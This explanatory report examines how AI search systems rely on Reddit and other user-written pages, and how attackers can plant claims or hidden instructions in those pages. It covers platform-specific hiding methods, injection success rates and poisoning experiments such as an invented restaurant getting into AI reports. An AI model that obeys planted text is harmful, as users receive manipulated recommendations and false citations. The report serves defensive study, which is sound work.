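The Ahrefs figures are shares of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. But Reddit's proportional fall is similar in both counts, about 88 percent for Ahrefs and 86 percent for Promptwatch. Promptwatch warned that a data-collection problem might have affected its figures, but this is less likely to explain the whole drop now that a second firm has found one of similar size. Southern (2026), in *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*, argued that the commonly cited explanation had not been established as the cause. Promptwatch found smaller falls in Google's products, 11 percent in AI Overviews and 31 percent in AI Mode.

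Reddit's share had dropped before and recovered, so a count from one month is a poor guide to the next. Semrush tracked more than 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks in 2025 and found that Reddit's share of ChatGPT answers fell from close to 60 percent to about 10 percent. Sergei Rogulin, Semrush's head of organic and AI visibility, said ChatGPT had become more resilient to manipulation. Reddit's share then nearly tripled in the November 2025 to February 2026 data behind Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search*.

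*The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) ranks Wikipedia first even after the latest fall, with 10.1 percent of citations to the top 50 sites. Its share of all citations must be lower.

User-written pages can affect grounding only when the system searches the web. Ahrefs examined 66.6 million ChatGPT answers from free, logged-out sessions in August and September 2026, and 14.4 percent involved a web search. Paid and reasoning versions may search more often.

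Few independent counts show how much AI search systems rely on user-written pages. An academic audit, *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), studied a different problem, AI-generated text in the pages these systems cite. It used a detection program called Pangram and classed about 16 percent of the cited pages it could collect as AI-generated. Reddit was among the 35 domains with the most such pages, so a link to a forum thread doesn't guarantee that a person wrote from experience.

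### Pages that ChatGPT finds but doesn't cite

An AI search system may keep reading a site even if it cites the site less often. *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)* (Linehan, 2026) compared the pages ChatGPT retrieved with those it cited. A separate channel for Reddit pages supplied 16.2 million of the 46.8 million results, or about 35 percent. ChatGPT cited only 1.93 percent of the results from that channel, and these made up about 1.3 percent of all its citations. The figures exclude Reddit pages that ChatGPT retrieved through ordinary web search.

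Linehan concludes that ChatGPT uses Reddit extensively to understand topics and then cites other sites. The data can't confirm this, because ChatGPT receives a result's title and address before it opens the page, and it may never have opened many of the threads. But any thread it did read without citing would be missing from the industry counts.

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* describes two searches from the same account, four days apart. In the first, for tips on selling through the live-selling marketplace Whatnot, Reddit supplied 48 of the 71 pages that ChatGPT fetched and six of its eight citations. In the second, for AI live-chat software, Reddit supplied 84 of 221 pages and none of the 11 citations. Two searches can't establish a pattern, but they show that the gap between Reddit's share of fetched pages and its share of citations can vary considerably.

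In STORM and Co-STORM, by contrast, user-written pages made up almost the same share of retrieved pages as of cited pages. ChatGPT's choice of which retrieved pages to cite seems to affect the cited share much more, which may be why the academic studies report such low citation figures for OpenAI's systems.

In Google searches about beauty and personal care, Reddit had 3.89 percent of the ordinary listings but 6.78 percent of the AI Overview citations, according to GrowByData's *Reddit gets 7% of retail AI Overview citations*. Query fan-out, in which the system runs extra queries related to the user's, may explain part of this difference, because those queries can find threads that rank poorly for the user's original words.

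### Why the systems use community pages

Many people want to know what something is like to use, and a company's own site is rarely the best place to find out. MediaPost gives the example of someone looking for the best customer-management software for a startup. A vendor's page typically offers a demonstration, while a Reddit thread compares ten options. The Ahrefs count fits this explanation. Official pages made up 63.4 percent of ChatGPT's references for factual questions, such as those about prices and features, but 46.4 percent for comparisons, which left a larger share for independent reviews and users' opinions.

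Reliance on user-written pages also varies by subject. The search consultant Aleyda Solis found that social and community sites made up 45.7 percent of the top cited sources for online software, weighted by how often each source appeared. The largest group for online shopping was competitors, marketplaces and other retailers.

Search Engine Journal guesses that its two results differ because some subjects have little official material. Practical advice for Whatnot sellers is concentrated in one Reddit community, whereas makers of chat software publish prices, documentation and comparisons. Google blamed a similar shortage for some of the early errors in AI Overviews.

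Freshness is a weaker explanation. Forum users may discuss a new product or a fault before any official page mentions it, and an earlier Ahrefs study found that ChatGPT cited pages 458 days newer than Google's ordinary results. But in Linehan's data, the pages ChatGPT cited from ordinary search had a median age of about 500 days, and it tended not to cite the newest ones. For the Whatnot question, ChatGPT's search allowed threads up to ten years old.

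User preference is another possible reason, but neither the industry counts nor the academic studies tested whether people prefer answers that cite communities, for example by showing them the same answer with different links. Peec AI says that AI engines trust Reddit's authentic discussions, but this is an interpretation of citation counts.

Licences can make Reddit's text easier to obtain. Inc. Russia reports that a 2024 agreement gave Google access to Reddit's content for training AI models. This appears to be the $60 million-a-year deal behind the headline about the glue joke. OpenAI also has a licensing agreement with Reddit. Because Reddit restricts automated access, a licence may help both with training on old threads and with retrieving current ones.

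Linehan thinks ChatGPT's separate Reddit channel is probably a dedicated connection to the site's data. Search Engine Journal found no Reddit pages in Bing's results for the Whatnot question, although ChatGPT had fetched 48 Reddit threads. It concluded that ChatGPT must reach Reddit some other way, perhaps through OpenAI's own index or a licensed feed.

A licence doesn't guarantee citations, however. Reddit's citations collapsed between March and late September 2026, even as the combined share of OpenAI's licensed partners rose from 7.5 to 12.5 percent of citations among the 200 most-cited domains. Licences may still become more important for access, because Reddit plans to require a login for most use of the site. Systems without a licence would then probably find fewer threads, but an attacker could still open an account and post.

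## Which properties of user-written text let it carry an attack?

An attacker who can post on a forum still needs the post to be retrieved, to remain effective after chunking, and to look like something the model should use. Several habits of forum writing and some platform features help with this. Curated pages share more of these properties than one might expect, and researchers have measured only a few of them directly. Attackers can also hide text from readers, although platforms limit how much an ordinary poster can hide.

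### Many authors at one address

A forum thread may put the writing of fifty people who have never met under a single web address, whereas a newspaper article usually has one or two authors and an editor responsible for all of it. Zhang and colleagues found that none of their three open systems filters text within a page, so once a search returns the full thread, the model receives a stranger's reply along with the rest.

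Chunking can then separate the replies from the names of the people who wrote them. Suppose two people reply one after the other in the thread about clover, and the chunk keeps their words but not their usernames:

> I'm a vet, and I see dogs with sore paws every spring.
> Pellworth Lawn Salt cleared my lawn in a week, and it's safe for dogs.

A forum reader can see that the second line comes from a different account, perhaps one opened yesterday. The chunk doesn't show this, so a vet seems to be recommending the product. An attacker can create this impression just by replying below a vet's post, without pretending to be a vet.

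Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Guo and Wei compared threads with and without usernames, so the size of this effect is unknown. It probably matters more for planted claims than for planted instructions, because people judge a claim partly by who makes it. The problem is milder in curated text. A chunk of a news article may contain a quotation without the speaker's name, but a reporter chose the speaker and an editor read the quotation.

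### Questions, advice and commands

People often ask forums the same questions that others later ask a search tool. Dense retrieval compares meanings, so a thread titled "Has anyone got rid of clover without hurting the dog?" scores well for a similar question. A government leaflet called "Lawn management guidance" may match less closely even if it contains better information.

Zhang and colleagues used this resemblance to collect questions about medical supplements. They searched two years of post titles in Reddit communities such as r/Supplements and r/Peptides for phrases like "should I take" and "is it safe". A language model then rewrote the posts as questions for a research agent, keeping the supplement names and personal details but removing Reddit's acronyms and other quirks. After removing near-duplicates, they had 460 questions.

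Forum posts evidently need little rewriting to serve as queries. But the researchers picked posts that asked for help with a decision, so the exercise doesn't show how many users of AI search ask questions this way. Many curated publishers also use the question-and-answer form on their FAQ pages.

Forum replies often phrase advice as commands, such as "try vinegar", "don't buy the cheap one" or "ignore the guy above". A planted recommendation therefore looks like the replies around it, and even a planted instruction has the same grammar as much of the thread. Guo and Wei included harmless commands in their test pages, presumably because a detector that flags every command would constantly raise false alarms.

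Searching for more specific wording still produces many false alarms. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, such as those telling an AI to disregard its earlier orders. They found 27,860 matches but confirmed only 12,075 after checking the context. The recurring false alarms included tutorials, code samples and articles about the attack itself.

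Curated text gives readers commands almost as much as user-written text does, since recipes, manuals and first-aid pages consist largely of them. It less often tells readers to disregard what someone else on the page has just said.

### Slang, jokes and votes

Forum users misspell words, drop punctuation and use abbreviations that only their community understands, so a security filter can't treat odd writing as a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues found that a language model predicted ordinary forum snippets slightly less well than snippets with planted text added, so a filter that removed unusual writing would tend to remove legitimate posts. Odd writing is a more useful warning sign in edited text, which is more regular.

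Forum jokes rarely have labels because writers expect readers to recognise the tone. Professional satire usually appears on a site or in a column known for it, but copying it elsewhere can remove that signal, as happened with the piece about eating rocks. Moderators may also leave up an attacker's absurd falsehood because they take it for a joke. The evidence for this property is a few well-known errors, none of which were attacks.

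Votes matter because many forums order replies by them, and a reply's position can decide whether it falls within a system's word limit. By default, one of Co-STORM's steps inspects only the first chunk from each page. Zhang and colleagues always added their planted text at the end, the worst place for an attacker. They note that automated accounts could upvote a comment to move it towards the top, but they didn't test how much this would help.

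An attacker does not always need fake votes, because some Reddit communities consistently upvote low-credibility material. If the extracted text includes the vote count, the model may also treat a high score as a sign that the comment is reliable. Outsiders cannot vote on a curated page, where an editor decides what goes at the top.

### Threads that stay open for years

Many forum threads remain in search results for years, and their text can change in that time. On Reddit, for example, users can edit their comments after others have voted on them. A helpful comment from 2019 can become an advertisement in 2026 and keep its old score, with only a small mark to show the edit. Newspaper archives also last for years and sometimes change, but only the newspaper's editors can change them.

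Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on web pages in October 2025, then looked up older copies of those pages. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1 percent already contained an instruction. The figure was 77.3 percent for copies from six months earlier and 65.8 percent for copies from a year earlier.

These percentages describe the age of instructions still online in October 2025, not the chance that a new instruction survives for a year, because the sample excluded anything moderators had already deleted. Site operators had also placed most of the instructions on their own pages, where no moderator would remove them. The decade-old glue comment and the long-lived Wikipedia hoaxes are better evidence of how long user-written text can last, although they are individual cases. Search engines may also rank old threads lower or drop them, and Zhang and colleagues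 didn't measure how their results would change over time.

| Property | What it helps | Evidence so far | Do curated pages share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many authors at one address | Mainly planted claims | Three systems don't filter within a page; nobody tested the loss of names | Partly, in quotations |
| Question-and-reply form | Retrieval of either kind of text | Forum posts needed little rewriting to serve as queries | Yes, on FAQ pages |
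| Advice and commands | Either attack | More than half of phrase matches were false alarms | Yes, in manuals and recipes |
| Irregular spelling and slang | Getting past filters | Honest snippets looked odder than planted ones | Rarely |
| Jokes without labels | Planted claims | A few well-known errors | Sometimes, when a site republishes satire |
| Votes | A better position on the page | Known from system designs, but untested | No |
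| Old threads that authors can edit | Either attack | Single cases lasting about ten years | They last, but strangers can't edit them |

### Text that readers don't see

An attacker can also include text that the model reads but people don't see. A web page contains words and markup, the code that controls how a browser displays them. Software that prepares pages for a model often removes the markup and keeps the words, including words the markup was hiding. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which deals with hidden instructions in documents, treats this mismatch between displayed and extracted text as the core of the problem.

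The carrier is the part of a page that holds the planted text. One carrier is the hidden span, which is text styled so that people can't see it, for instance by making it transparent or matching its colour to the background. *PhantomLint* (2025), which presents a detector for hidden instructions, reports that matching colours are the most common method and that many academic papers have contained instructions in white text. A reader sees empty space, but once an extractor discards the styling, nothing distinguishes the hidden words from the rest of the text.

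Off-screen styling places text far outside the visible window. Web designers use it for words meant only for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. An extractor that ignores layout also keeps this text.

Images can have a written description, called alt text, for people who can't see them. Browsers normally display alt text only if the image fails to load. Text extractors often keep it because it may be the only text about the image.

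ARIA labels, named after a web accessibility standard, serve a similar purpose for other parts of a page, such as a button that shows only a cross. A screen reader announces the label, but sighted users never see it. Browser assistants that work from the accessibility tree may receive these labels. Simpler extractors often lose them because they delete the markup that contains them.

Zero-width characters take up no space, and they are part of the text itself, so they don't depend on markup. Some have legitimate uses in Indic scripts and combined emoji. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. Of these, 130 had no visible effect, although some might show up in other programs. Unicode tags are an invisible copy of the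 basic keyboard characters. Virtually no font displays them, but several leading models read them as ordinary text, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026).

Readers can't see when a character has been replaced with a look-alike. The Cyrillic "а" looks just like the Latin "a", but a computer stores them as different letters. A filter searching for a forbidden word can miss it if one letter is Cyrillic, while a model may still process it as the intended word.

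Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87 percent of 15,387 confirmed instructions planted on real websites were invisible to people, after adding results from two other search services to their Common Crawl data. Most were in places that browsers never display, such as HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends before the page. In the displayed part of pages, the most common way to hide text was low contrast with the background (2,397 cases). Other page elements covered the text in 1,860 cases, and the text was too small to read in 1,358. Only 20 cases used large offsets to push text off the screen.

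The low-contrast count may be too high, because the researchers set the limit at a contrast ratio of 4.5, a common accessibility standard, and many people can read text somewhat below it. They probably missed most text disguised with invisible or look-alike characters, because they searched for known phrases.

### How often hidden instructions work

Guo and Wei's OpenRAG-Soc benchmark measures how often models follow instructions in these carriers. It has 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts, plus a small set of PDFs and SVG images. Each page with a planted instruction has a matching control page, so the researchers can separate the effect of the instruction from changes in retrieval.

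They tested BM25, a standard sparse retriever, and several dense ones, including E5 and BGE. The answers came from four open models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Without the defences that Guo and Wei went on to test, the models obeyed this often:

| Carrier | Pages | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden spans | 1,330 | 34.0% | 27.0–41.0% |
| Off-screen styling | 1,280 | 30.1% | 23.2–36.6% |
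| Image descriptions | 1,280 | 27.8% | 21.0–34.0% |
| Zero-width characters | 1,330 | 23.2% | 17.5–29.0% |
| ARIA labels | 980 | 9.6% | 7.2–12.4% |

The average is 24.9 percent. The intervals for the first four carriers overlap, so their order could easily change in another test. ARIA labels clearly did worse. Guo and Wei don't explain why, but their software may have dropped many of the labels before the model could read them. Even the "undefended" runs apparently included the standard template's warning to ignore instructions in the retrieved text.

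Guo and Wei used an automatic detector to judge whether a model had obeyed. When they checked it against three human raters, it caught 89 percent of the obedient answers, and 92 percent of the answers it flagged were obedient. They say this check covered 1,200 answers, but their published counts add up to 1,400. When they rescored part of the data by hand, the average success rate changed by less than one percentage point.

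Guo and Wei also tried the attack on 2,350 real pages from blogs, product documentation and technical forums. It succeeded 22.7 percent of the time with the original instructions and 28.9 percent with a set that testers had adapted to get past the defences. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the constructed pages. But they don't give separate results for forums and product documentation, which would have let us compare user-written and curated text.

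OpenRAG-Soc has no curated comparison set, so it can't show that social text is a better carrier than edited text. A hidden span would presumably work just as well on a newspaper's site if an attacker could get one published there. About half of the pages are "visible" variants, and the results don't separate these from the hidden ones. The four models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and three are small.

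The rates also don't measure the risk in an ordinary search. The benchmark is full of planted instructions, whereas Khodayari and colleagues confirmed them on about eight in every million pages they searched. Each rate is also a share of all test questions, so it depends both on how often the planted chunk reached the model and on how often the model then obeyed it. If the chunk reached the model in half of the tests, a success rate of 34 percent would mean that the model obeyed it in 68 percent of those tests.

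#### Why other tests give different rates

In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested eight places to hide an instruction in web pages they had built. They gave two models the full HTML and visible text of each page and asked for a summary. Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29 percent) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16 percent). In one case, an instruction in the page's description tag made Llama write its summary in the voice of a pirate.

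Description tags, code comments and fully transparent text accounted for nearly all the successes. Image descriptions, ARIA labels and text that the browser doesn't display at all produced none, although image descriptions and hidden spans worked well in OpenRAG-Soc. Each technique appeared on only about 17 or 18 pages, so chance may explain some of the difference. The models also received the markup, which could have revealed that the text was hidden.

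Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models the same 100 pages in four forms, with a different real instruction in each page. The models followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1 percent when it was HTML. Small models followed it most often, in 8.0 percent of plain-text runs. Removing the markup apparently makes a hidden instruction look like any other sentence on the page.

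HTML looked safer partly because more of its runs failed. The model produced an error in 20.3 percent of HTML runs, mostly because the page was too long for it, compared with 0.7 percent of plain-text runs. The attack success rate for plain text may also be too low, because stripped text doesn't include HTTP headers, so some of the instructions may never have reached the model.

Even 8 percent is far below most of the OpenRAG-Soc rates. The instructions in the study with the lower rates came from real websites, where people wrote them for many different reasons, and the models read whole pages instead of a few short chunks. A planted sentence makes up more of a chunk than of a page, which may make it harder for the model to ignore. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which factor matters most.

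The OpenRAG-Soc rate for zero-width characters should be treated with particular caution. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) used invisible characters to hide entire instructions in trivia questions. Each instruction told the model to give a particular wrong answer. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, obeyed at most 1.1 percent of the time when they had no tools and no hint about the hidden text. With a tool for running Python code, the rate ranged from 0 to 11 percent. It approached 100 percent for the most susceptible models only when the system prompt, which someone posting a comment can't normally change, also pointed them to the hidden characters.

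Graves's models had to decode the invisible characters before they could read the instruction. Guo and Wei don't say exactly how they used invisible characters, and their category also covers look-alike letters. If they only put invisible characters between ordinary letters, a model could have read the instruction without decoding anything. Their 23.2 percent is therefore a poor estimate for instructions that are completely invisible.

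### What an ordinary poster can hide

Most of these carriers need markup, and large platforms remove much of the markup users submit. Reddit users format comments with Markdown, a simple syntax for things like bold text and links. Markdown Guide, an independent reference site, lists HTML as unsupported on Reddit, so a commenter can't add hidden spans, off-screen styling or ARIA labels. Reddit does have spoiler tags, which hide text until a reader clicks it, and the Reddit comment used against the Comet browser had one.

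X also doesn't accept HTML in posts, but it lets people add descriptions to their images. Discourse, a widely used forum program, accepts some HTML. Discourse's *Formatting posts using markdown, BBCode, and HTML* explains that the program removes inline styles for security reasons, which rules out the usual ways of hiding a span or moving it off the screen. Discourse does allow image descriptions, spoilers and sections that open when a reader clicks. Other forum programs may be less strict. phpBB, for example, normally lets posters choose a text colour, which could match the background. Comment systems on blogs and news sites have their own rules. One of them, FastComments, accepts Markdown and a simple subset of HTML.

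Wiki editors have more options because MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, supports a subset of HTML, according to Wikipedia's help page *Help:HTML in wikitext*. MediaWiki refuses some elements, including forms, embedded pages and raw image tags, in some cases for security reasons, according to Wikimedia, which maintains the software. But editors can use styling and ARIA labels on almost all permitted tags, according to a copy of MediaWiki's own help page, *Ajuda:HTML al wikitext*. An editor could therefore hide a sentence from people reading the article. Anyone who checks the edit can still see the sentence, because the edit history displays the source text of each change. The sentence might last much longer on a small wiki where nobody checks edits.

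Invisible and look-alike characters need no markup. The formatting guides for Reddit and Discourse don't cover them, and a platform may remove some and keep others, so an attacker or defender would have to test each site. Of the carriers in OpenRAG-Soc, image descriptions and invisible characters are the most widely available. Hidden spans had the highest success rate but are mostly available to wiki editors and people with their own sites.

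The Common Crawl results fit this pattern. Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6 percent of the instructions to site operators, who control every part of their pages. Another 17.6 percent were in contributed content such as job postings, and only 1.8 percent were in comments and other user posts. However, the instructions in user posts appeared on 81 of the 285 websites that had any planted instruction (28 percent). An operator can repeat one instruction on thousands of pages, while a commenter usually adds one at a time. Common Crawl also collects little from social media feeds, so the true share for user posts may be higher.

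Even the strictest platform accepts ordinary sentences. A planted claim works best when it looks like any other comment, so the attacker has no reason to hide it. Visible instructions are more likely to attract a moderator's attention, but models sometimes follow them. Guo and Wei examined the attacks that got past their defences and found that 49 percent were commands in the visible text of the page.

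## How does one planted comment get into many answers?

Planted text can change an answer only if the system retrieves it and the model then uses it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. For a question q, a planted text p and the answer a that the attacker wants, we can write them as:

p ∈ top(k, q)
model(q, p) = a

Here top(k, q) is the set of k passages the retriever ranks highest for the question q. In the second line, the model receives only the planted text. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside other passages.

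A text can meet one condition and fail the other. A forum post that only asks "How do I get rid of clover?" closely matches a user's question about clover, but it gives the model no product to name. A post praising the fictitious Pellworth Lawn Salt names a product but may rank too low if it never mentions clover.

### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues tested RAG systems with fixed collections and assumed the attacker could add texts to those collections. One collection held 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. The researchers picked 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and added five texts per question to the collection. The system retrieved five passages for each question and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 percent of the questions. Without the attack, it answered 70 percent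 correctly.

Larger collections gave little protection. The attack succeeded on 99 percent of questions when the collection held 5.2 million passages and on 91 percent when it held 8.8 million. A planted text competes only with the few passages most similar to the question, so millions of passages on other subjects make no difference.

Zou and colleagues also tried simpler texts on the Wikipedia questions:

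| Planted texts | Share of planted texts retrieved | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false claim alone | 48% | 69% |
| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| Texts written to meet both conditions | 96% | 97% |

Text that only repeated the question always ranked highly but almost never worked. False claims alone worked more often than their retrieval rate would suggest, probably because each question had five of them and one was often enough. Planted claims and planted instructions had the same goal in this test, so their success rates can be compared, which is not usually possible. The instructions did worse than the texts written to meet both conditions, partly because the retriever found them less often.

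The 97 percent figure depends on a set-up that helped the attacker. The attacker planted five texts for each question and the system read five passages, so on average 4.8 of them came from the attacker. A comment planted in a forum thread would normally appear alongside other people's replies, and a search would return other pages as well.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested whether planted texts still work when more passages contain the correct answer. In their version of the Wikipedia test, adding such passages cut the same attack's success rate from 62 to 11 percent of questions. On a second set of questions, the rate fell from 81 to 20 percent. In the Wikipedia test, the retrieval score for the planted texts halved, from 0.96 to 0.48, but the success rate fell by more than four-fifths. The correct passages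 therefore seem to have kept some planted texts from being retrieved and also made the model less likely to base its answer on the rest.

Zou and colleagues' attacker also has to know the question in advance. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), which presents a rival attack, reports that the method loses much of its effect when the attacker doesn't have the user's question to copy. An attacker who knows the questions still needs new texts for each one. At five texts per question, targeting 1,000 questions would take 5,000 forum posts.

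Many systems also process pages more heavily than the one that Zou and colleagues tested. They cut pages into chunks and then use a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate chunk in detail and puts the chunks in a new order. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question survives chunking:

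retention = similarity of the best chunk / similarity of the whole document

They found that a reranker reliably keeps a chunk when this ratio is about 0.7 or more. With the smallest chunks they tried, all 100 documents made by the *PoisonedRAG* method fell below 0.7, with a median of 0.32. Nie and colleagues also built an attack that survives chunking much better, so chunking isn't a lasting defence. Chunking may not matter much for comments anyway, because the false claims in *PoisonedRAG* were only about 30 words long, and a text that short usually fits into one chunk.

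### When the retriever never finds the text

Many researchers who study planted instructions don't test whether a system would retrieve them. They put the malicious text directly into the model's input, or have the user ask about the "latest email" when the latest email is the malicious one. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues asked whether a system would find such a text in response to an ordinary question.

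They used 11 standard test collections covering subjects such as finance, medicine and scientific abstracts, with between about 26,000 and 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 questions per collection, they added one malicious text and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. If d₅ is the fifth-ranked legitimate document, the text has to satisfy:

similarity(q, p) > similarity(q, d₅)

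The plain malicious text never did in any of the 11 collections. To get around this, Chang and colleagues used a program to add a few words that raise the text's ranking for a chosen question.

Their malicious text was an instruction to give the same answer to any question, and it was unrelated to the questions' subjects. The result therefore applies more to planted instructions than to planted claims, which are usually on topic. In the *PoisonedRAG* tests, the retriever found between 36 and 99 percent of the false claims that had no added question, depending on the collection. Those tests used other retrievers and five texts per question instead of one, so the gap may not be due only to the difference between claims and instructions.

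A planted text also faces more competition on some subjects than on others. Chang and colleagues found that even their improved texts sometimes failed when a collection had many documents close to the question. A new page promoting a product in a crowded field, such as antivirus software, would have the same problem.

### Adding to a page that already ranks

These results suggest that a few texts can control an answer once the system retrieves them, but that getting the system to retrieve a new text is hard. In Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov's attack, the attacker avoids this difficulty by adding words to a page that the system already retrieves. The attacker only needs to know which pages tend to come up for a subject, not the user's exact question.

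This works for many answers only if the same page comes up for many questions. Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if a system retrieves it for at least two different questions on the same topic. They measured recurrence among the user-written pages that the three open systems retrieved for their 176 questions:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring user-written pages | 54 | 163 | 40 |
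| Most questions for which one page appeared | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Topics with at least one recurring page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

OmniThink retrieved the fewest pages, but it retrieved one video comparing two vacuum cleaners for all 11 questions on that topic.

The number of recurring pages varied greatly by topic. STORM found 48 about cancelling Comcast's internet service, 24 about dating apps for divorced men over 50, and one about weight-loss supplements. The number of questions explains only part of this. The Comcast topic had 33 questions, which gave pages more chances to recur, but dating apps had 11, half as many as the 22 for weight-loss supplements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities' websites and similar sources dominate the search results for weight-loss supplements.

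One comment may also reach more than one system. STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages, about a fifth of their combined list. Overlap is expected because all three open systems get their results from Google through the same search service. A system that uses another search engine might retrieve different threads.

Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also cited the same pages repeatedly. It cited 102 user-written pages for more than one question on the same topic, and every topic had at least one such page. It cited one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's service 19 times. OpenAI Deep Research cited too few user-written pages for a comparison.

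These overlaps come from closely related questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write ten rephrasings of each starting question, varying features such as formality and urgency. Real users would probably ask about a wider range of things, and a page that appears for ten versions of "how to cancel Comcast" may not appear for a question about a disputed bill.

### A test with 13 words

Zhang and colleagues then tested what happens when an attacker changes a recurring page. They simulated the change without editing the real pages. Their software intercepted each system's search results and, whenever these included the target page, added the planted words to the end of that page's search snippet. Otherwise, it left the results unchanged.

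All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to research and write their reports. For each topic, the researchers invented something to promote, such as a restaurant or a dating app, and prepared a recommendation of about 13 words. The typical snippet originally had 24 words, so the planted words made up about a third of the altered snippet, but only 0.1 to 3.1 percent of everything the systems read.

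The main test altered one page per topic for each system, the user-written page that had appeared most often in earlier, clean runs. The researchers recorded whether the system retrieved the altered text (exposure) and whether the finished report named the invented thing (a mention). Probability theory connects the two:

P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure) + P(no exposure) × P(mention | no exposure)

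The last term was zero, because no report named an invented product that the system hadn't read about. The mention rate over all runs is therefore the exposure rate times the mention rate in exposed runs:

Co-STORM: 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307
STORM: 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.370
OmniThink: 0.574 × 0.378 = 0.217

One altered page put an invented product name into about 31 percent of Co-STORM's reports, 37 percent of STORM's and 22 percent of OmniThink's.

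Zhang and colleagues' abstract gives 38 to 51 percent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, but in the tables this range is the mention rate in exposed runs only. Across all runs, 34 percent of OmniThink reports, 55 percent of STORM reports and 61 percent of Co-STORM reports cited the altered page. A report can cite the page without naming the product, because the page also has genuine content.

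The systems handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM adds every snippet to its notes without filtering, and it cited the altered page in every exposed run. STORM simulates a discussion among several experts, some of whom may ignore the planted words. OmniThink keeps only the passages most similar to the section it is writing, which probably explains why it repeated the planted claim least often.

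Zhang and colleagues describe exposure as the bottleneck of the attack. This fits Co-STORM's citations, since the system cited the page whenever it retrieved it. It fits mentions less well, because in all three systems the mention rate in exposed runs was lower than the exposure rate. An attacker could therefore gain more by raising the mention rate in exposed runs than by raising the exposure rate.

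#### More pages

The researchers repeated the test with three altered pages per topic, and again with every retrieved page from one online community, such as a subreddit. The mention rates over all runs were:

| System | One page | Three pages | One whole community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 30.7% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| STORM | 37.1% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| OmniThink | 21.7% | 32.8% | 20.0% |

Altering more pages raised exposure in every system. The increase was small in Co-STORM, from 60.6 percent with one page to 66.1 percent with three, possibly because the three pages often appeared for the same questions.

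In OmniThink, exposure alone wasn't enough to get the planted name into an answer. Altering a whole community raised its exposure to 86.4 percent, but the mention rate in exposed runs fell to 23.1 percent, so the overall rate was slightly lower than with one altered page. Many of the additional pages may have been less relevant, so OmniThink's similarity filter could have dropped them. A real attacker would also have to write all those comments, and moderators are more likely to notice a name that suddenly appears in every thread.

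### An invented restaurant in Austin

One of the invented names was Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant near Austin, Texas. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes a run in which the researchers added a one-sentence recommendation of the restaurant to a result from r/austinfood, a Reddit community about Austin food. When asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, the system said that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended" for authentic food and linked to the Reddit thread.

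In another run, OmniThink read a full Reddit thread that ended with about 100 words of planted praise for Sol Azteca. Without the planted text, its report discussed three real restaurants (Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo). With it, the report introduced Sol Azteca as a notable destination that locals consistently recommended. The planted text had falsely claimed that locals recommended it.

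The report also wrongly cited the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho, two real competitors, for its praise of Sol Azteca. The altered Reddit thread was only third in the list of sources. A reader who followed the links beside the praise would have found no mention of Sol Azteca and might have concluded that the model had made the restaurant up.

### Longer text and easier topics

Zhang and colleagues shortened and lengthened the planted text for the Comcast questions, where it promoted an invented cancellation service. Eight words were usually enough to get the page cited but often not enough to get the service named. The mention rates in exposed runs were:

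| Planted words | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 15.4% | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| About 13 | 72.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| About 21 | 100% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| About 35 | 94.7% | 91.3% | 37.5% |
| About 131 | 100% | 76.2% | 50.0% |

For Co-STORM and STORM, most of the benefit of longer text came by about 20 words, roughly one sentence. OmniThink's rate varied without a clear pattern. Zhang and colleagues explain that longer text doesn't help if OmniThink's similarity filter never selects it.

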